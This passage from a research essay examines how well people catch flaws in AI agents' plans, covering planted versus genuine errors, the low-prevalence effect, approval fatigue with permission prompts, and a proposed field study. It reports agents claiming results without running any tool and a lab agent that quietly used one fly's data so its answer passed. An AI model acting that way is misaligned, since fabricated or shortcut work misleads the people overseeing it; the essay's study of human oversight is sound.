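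Some of the evidence on AI-written text fits this account. In *Critical or Compliant?*, for example, readers had trouble with missing premises. In the Accenture experiment, people found far more omissions when they also saw a list of the missing information, which turned each omission into text they could read. But for wrong statements, the published results give only the differences between groups, not each group's detection rate. The low detection rate for omissions without highlighting therefore shows that people often miss omissions, but not that they miss them more often than other errors.

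Editors in the errand experiment deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. People may react mainly to what is on the page, but deleting was also easier, since it took one click and adding meant writing a new step.

Other results suggest that omissions are not always harder to catch. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study most often fixed an omission, the ignored refunds, and least often fixed a wrong comparison that was visible in the code. The line that logged passwords was also on the screen, but almost no reviewer reported it unprompted.

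The difficulty therefore seems to depend on whether people start checking from the plan or from the request. In Porter, Votta and Basili's requirements experiment, readers who looked for particular faults, such as missing functions, were better at finding them. Someone who reads the plan from top to bottom will easily overlook the missing step for the manager's tickets, but someone who goes through the request will probably find it. An experiment could test this by showing half of the reviewers their request as a list of separate items beside the plan. If this account is right, the list should help them notice the missing step but do little to help them notice the card number in the shared folder. The items would have to come from the user's own words, because a model that left the manager out of the plan might also leave her out of the list.

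Unstated assumptions pose a similar problem, since the reader has to think of an alternative that the plan doesn't mention. A question can sometimes help. After answering the assumptions question, one of the twelve people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed saw that the plan put one stakeholder's perspective above another's, which the task description had not made explicit. This is one person's account, but the question was meant to expose this sort of flaw.

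### Whether planted flaws resemble agents' own errors

The planning errors found in research on agents differ from the flaws in the writing plans. *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents Through Synthesized User Inputs* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that writes requests containing several tasks and rules about their order. Each task has its own dummy tool, so the program can record the order in which an agent calls the tools and check it against the rules. With three to five tasks per request, agents built on GPT-3.5 made errors in 54 to 62 per cent of cases and agents built on GPT-4 in 22 to 36 per cent.

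Ji and colleagues sorted the errors that occurred on requests of manageable difficulty and found that 91 to 99.5 per cent were errors in the order of steps, and at most 8 per cent were forgotten tasks. Bad step order is the only category of flaw listed in the writing experiment that was never planted. In a written plan, such an error would appear as a contradiction within the plan or a conflict with the request.

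This doesn't mean that nearly all of agents' planning errors are ordering errors, because the requests consisted almost entirely of ordering rules and the basic version of the test had no dates or account numbers to get wrong. The researchers also checked the sequence of tool calls, rather than a plan that users had seen in advance.

The same study found that, in the agent design that forgot tasks most often, forgotten tasks fell from 8 per cent of errors with GPT-3.5 to none with GPT-4, so the typical flaw can change from one model to the next. In samples of 100 errors per agent, replacing particular words in the request removed 28 to 50 per cent of them, and another 8 to 28 per cent appeared in some runs but not others when the same request was repeated. Researchers who show every participant the same flawed plan are therefore showing one of many plans that the model might have written.

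More recently, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested the actions and answers of 13 agents using simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. A program worked out what the tools should have returned and checked each agent's calls and answer against that. In one experiment, Gurram replaced one value in the agent's first tool call with a wrong value of the right type, such as Manchester for London, another patient's number, or a date 180 days away.

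Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers was 52.4 per cent without the replacement and 74.5 per cent with it. In the pairs where the altered calls ran without an error message, the rise was 44.7 points. When three language models judged the answers with only a description of the task to compare them with, the measured rise was 2.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval that included zero. A user who reads a plan to update the record of patient 1042 likewise can't tell whether the number is wrong unless she knows the patient's number.

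These errors were also planted, so they show how much damage a plausible wrong value does, not how often agents produce one. The 52.4 per cent of runs that failed without any replacement are better evidence of agents' own errors, though some of those errors came from the test setup. The prompt didn't list the tools' input names, so agents guessed them wrongly. Agents also reported results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model, largely because the software accepted an action and a final answer in the same reply and then never carried out the action. Many of the models were old by 2026, and a commercial product may not have this fault.

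People missed some of these invented results. Three annotators judged 100 runs from the experiment with replaced values, and the program could check 85 of them. It classed 61 as wrong, and a majority of the annotators accepted 13 of those. In eight of these 13, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. The annotators also rejected five runs that the program classed as correct. In four of these, the agent had rightly refused to do something, such as booking a slot that was already taken. Gurram then compared all 18 disagreements with the recomputed tool results, which supported the program in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were ambiguous.

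The annotators had all agreed on 91 of the 100 runs. They had the same task descriptions as the judge models, so they shared the models' blind spot. Agreement between annotators, which researchers often report as a sign of quality, therefore doesn't show that an answer key is right.

No plan experiment has planted a flaw like an invented result, and none could, because a plan describes steps the agent has not yet taken. The step "Look up the patient's record" is correct whether or not the agent later does it. To catch errors like this, a reviewer has to see evidence that the tool ran.

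### How a mismatch would shift the detection rate

If planted flaws differ from agents' own errors, the measured detection rate could be too high or too low. Suppose reviewers detect a share *d* of each kind of flaw, and that this kind makes up a share *v* of the planted flaws and a share *w* of the agent's own. The measured rate then differs from the real one by

bias = Σ (v − w) × d

summed over all kinds. As an invented example, reviewers catch 60 per cent of conflicts with the request, 40 per cent of missing requirements and 10 per cent of wrong details. An experiment with equal numbers of each would report 37 per cent. If the agent's own errors were 20 per cent conflicts, 20 per cent missing requirements and 60 per cent wrong details, reviewers would catch only 26 per cent of them. If the mix were 60, 30 and 10 per cent, they would catch 49 per cent. Reviewers are equally skilled in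 all three cases.

A larger share of the flaws in newer models' plans may well be hard to see. A model that rarely forgets part of a request can still pick the wrong one of two people with the same name. Nobody appears to have measured this shift in plans that users approve, and the share could instead fall if agents learn to look up details before they write the plan.

Flaws of the same kind also vary in difficulty. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately avoided blatant mistakes, so their participants may have caught fewer flaws than they would have in plans where a model had made an obvious error. But participants could find the flaws from what was on the screen, which would make them easier to catch than a wrong account number that the user has to look up.

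The number of flaws in a plan also affects whether a reviewer notices any. Each flawed writing plan had one planted error. If a real plan had three, and a reviewer had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing each, she would notice at least one about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). She might notice one, reject the plan because of it, and still miss the other two.

Using agents' own errors, as He and colleagues did, ensures that the flaws are realistic, but researchers have to find the errors first. Any faults they overlook stay in the test as part of supposedly sound plans. Participants would probably overlook those faults too, so the measured detection rate comes out too high. Automatic answer keys can also contain unnoticed errors. When Gurram audited the stored solutions for 945 of the simulated tasks, 360 contradicted the request the agent had received, often because they named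 a different product or appointment date. An experimenter who planted flaws by altering those 360 solutions would have started from plans that were already wrong.

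## Whether the experiments predict review in everyday use

Even if the planted flaws were exactly the kinds that agents produce, they would probably be more common than in everyday use. At least half of the plans in both plan experiments were flawed, whereas a user of a good agent may see a flawed plan only occasionally, and people tend to miss problems they rarely see. But users may be better at catching flaws than paid participants, because they know what they want and have to live with the result. The evidence from real work mostly suggests that people catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use, though very little of it concerns plans.

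### Objections when flaws are rare

Suppose a reviewer has a detection rate H of 0.60 and a false alarm rate F of 0.20. If π is the share of plans that are flawed, then

justified share of objections = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

The first two rows of the table apply this to 1,000 plans, with H and F held fixed.

| Flawed plans in 1,000 | H | F | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | Needless objections | Justified objections |
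|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 75% |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 12 | 8 | 196 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 6 | 14 | 49 | 11% |

When 2 per cent of plans are flawed, the same reviewer raises about 16 needless objections for every flaw she catches. Each objection takes time, because she has to write feedback, wait for a new plan and read it, so she may well start to object less often.

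The last row shows what happens if she does so while her ability to tell flawed plans from sound ones stays the same (d′ = 1.10). She objects to only 5 per cent of sound plans, but her detection rate falls to 29 per cent. She avoids 147 needless objections and misses six more flaws. That is sensible unless a missed flaw does more harm than about 24 needless objections, as a wrong payment easily could.

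### Searching for rare targets

Psychologists have found this fall in detection many times and call it the low-prevalence effect. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment (*Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, 2005), people looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of them did.

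*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their d′ did not change reliably. The last row of the table shows the same kind of change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons could not be included because they lacked the necessary data.

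The shift was larger when the researchers told people after every picture whether they had been right. In some related tasks without such feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to count doubtful cases as targets. Users of agents get uneven feedback. When a plan works, they learn that approving it was right, but they may never find out that a plan left a card number in a shared folder. It is therefore hard to say how strong the effect would be for plans, and no experiment appears to have tested it by varying the share of flawed plans.

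People do not always miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), many of the misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had responded too fast. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often even when they could correct their answers. A few seconds to withdraw an approval might still help a user who clicks too quickly.

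People who often catch one kind of flaw may still miss a rarer kind. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game who had to spot 78 illegal items found 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, but if rarity explains part of the gap, a user who often corrects dates could still overlook the one plan in a thousand that shares her card number.

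The best test in real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory. Half of these cases had cancer, and the six missed 12 per cent of them. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had gone unnoticed in the clinic.

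False alarms were less common in the clinic (20 per cent against 27), although that difference could be due to chance. These rates give a d′, a measure of discrimination, of about 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. The change in the radiologists' threshold alone would have raised misses from 12 to about 23 per cent. The rest of the increase would come from poorer discrimination, but this split is only approximate because there were only 50 cancers and the mix of readers differed.

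Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real. If so, having something at stake didn't keep these experts from missing rare cases.

### Complacency and skipped reviews

People may also check a system less because it usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones because users relax and failures become harder to notice, but they don't measure this. One possible mechanism is wandering attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per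 cent of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

Figures from Claude Code fit the idea of complacency. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, though most of the requests were probably harmless, as with the older figure of 93 per cent. Hyrax's article about the change reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

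That is far below the 60 per cent of unrequested actions that people refused in Yan's experiment, which had only 18 requests. The comparison is loose, because a shell command is harder to judge than a lounge pass purchase. The decline within sessions looks like fatigue, but the people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic was also explaining why it had made automatic checking the default, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

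Plans seem to get more attention. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of them and infers that developers read plans carefully. That rate shows that they don't approve every plan by reflex, but some rejections must come from new wishes, such as the window seat on the train. The 39 per cent figure also casts doubt on the table's 2 per cent rate of unsuitable plans. At 2 per cent, a reviewer with H = 0.60 and F = 0.20 would reject only 21 per cent of plans, so programmers may meet unsuitable plans much more often, or reject sound ones more freely.

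Many users set their agents to act without asking them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of those 105, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files (some reports involved both). According to The Decoder's account of an Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may come from fatigue or deadlines rather than greater trust.

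Laboratory participants, by contrast, always get the plan and usually can't continue without responding to it. If a user reads only a share *r* of her plans, her overall detection rate is at most about *r* × H. Someone who catches 60 per cent of the flaws in the plans she reads, but reads only half of her plans, catches 30 per cent overall.

### Stakes, background knowledge and suspicion

Participants earn their hourly pay even if a fictional user's card payment goes wrong, and they have to understand somebody else's request before they can judge the plan. A real user wrote the request and knows things it doesn't mention, such as when her meeting ends. These differences suggest that users could catch more errors than participants do.

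Stakes seem to help people find rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare was weaker when they were motivated by the task itself. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets, but how often a target appeared still mattered more than the reward. So a user who cares about the outcome will probably still miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare.

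Background knowledge is a clearer advantage, though users don't always have it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom said they had to trust the agent when it used tools they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Many developers also treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. That gives them a reason to read the plan closely, but if they miss a flaw in it, they are less likely to look for its effects in the code.

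Participants may also suspect that the plans contain planted flaws. The feedback form in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment may have prompted this suspicion. Such hints can have a large effect, as they did when researchers asked code reviewers to look for security problems. But suspicion can't have inflated every result, since He and colleagues' participants trusted nearly all the plans.

The net effect of these influences probably depends on the flaw. A user who wants to be home on Tuesday night has a good chance of noticing a Wednesday return, perhaps better than that of a participant who has just read about an imaginary trip. But knowing her own wishes won't help her notice that a folder is shared or that one digit of an account number is wrong. For flaws like these, experiments are more likely to overestimate how often people catch errors in everyday use.

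### Checking an agent's work in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory whose members test how well agents do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent instead used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the result fell within the allowed margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

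Reviewing the plan might not have helped, since the agent could have departed from a sound plan. The team recognised the fault because they knew their field's norm of computing a value for each fly before averaging. A participant recruited online wouldn't know that norm, and a researcher in a hurry might never open the record.

The lead researcher on the project, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, also had his own quick checks. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so two lines on a plot should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot can still look plausible when an agent confuses programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one, which can shift every label by one video frame.

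The people in Passi and Singh's cases had time to investigate and were looking for agents' failures, so most users probably check less thoroughly. Passi and Singh give no detection rates, but their cases suggest that real checking depends on expertise, an easy test that exposes the likely error, and the time and authority to act. The plan experiments varied none of these. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give time, training and authority to anyone they make responsible for an agent.

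### Planting flaws in users' own work

No published study appears to have planted rare flaws in an agent's plans while people used it for their own work. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these tests from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software had added a threat to 2.9 per cent of bags.

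Screeners' scores on planted items predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Planted items can therefore measure how well people detect real ones, at least when the two look alike. The scores cover only detections, because the system didn't record false alarms in a form that could be used to calculate F. The screeners also knew about the monitoring and learned at once whether a suspected threat was a planted one.

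A similar test of plan review could run for eight weeks with users who had agreed that a program might sometimes alter a plan. For about one plan in 50, the program would show the user an altered copy, for instance with the train journey home moved to Wednesday. It would keep the original and never pass the altered copy to the agent. If the user named the flaw, the program would show her the original, as if the agent had corrected its mistake. If she approved the altered plan, the program would block it before the agent acted and restore the original.

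It would then have to decide whether to tell her about the change. Silence would keep the test realistic, but a user who believes she is coming home on Wednesday might book a hotel for the wrong nights. Evans and colleagues didn't have this problem because the patients' names were fictitious, and they told a radiologist that a case was inserted only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. For plans, it would be safer to tell the user straight away whenever the change could affect what she does next, even though this may make her more careful afterwards.

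The planted flaws may also make people more vigilant. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that inserting probe trials made people miss fewer rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each mammogram, so the benefit for a real service is uncertain. Researchers could estimate the effect by planting flaws at different rates in different groups. Asking for consent also warns users, and researchers could measure this effect by comparing how long users spend on plans before and after agreeing to take part.

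The test would need many people. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted items per screener give a reasonably reliable score. If one plan in 50 were altered, a user would have to review 5,000 plans to see 100 planted flaws, which would take about four years at five plans every working day. In eight weeks at that pace, she would review 200 plans and see four planted flaws, so researchers could measure detection rates only for groups. To estimate a detection rate near 60 per cent to within 5 percentage points, they would need about 370 planted flaws, or 93 users, if the answers were independent. If each user's answers had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, they would need about 175 users.

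Experts would also have to judge a sample of the unaltered plans without knowing whether users had approved them. Their judgments would show which rejections were justified and how often the agent makes real mistakes, so researchers could replace the invented 2 per cent with a measured figure. After the eight weeks, the same users could review plans in a laboratory, where half of the plans would be flawed. Comparing their detection rates in the two settings would show how far the laboratory figure overstates or understates what they catch in their own work.
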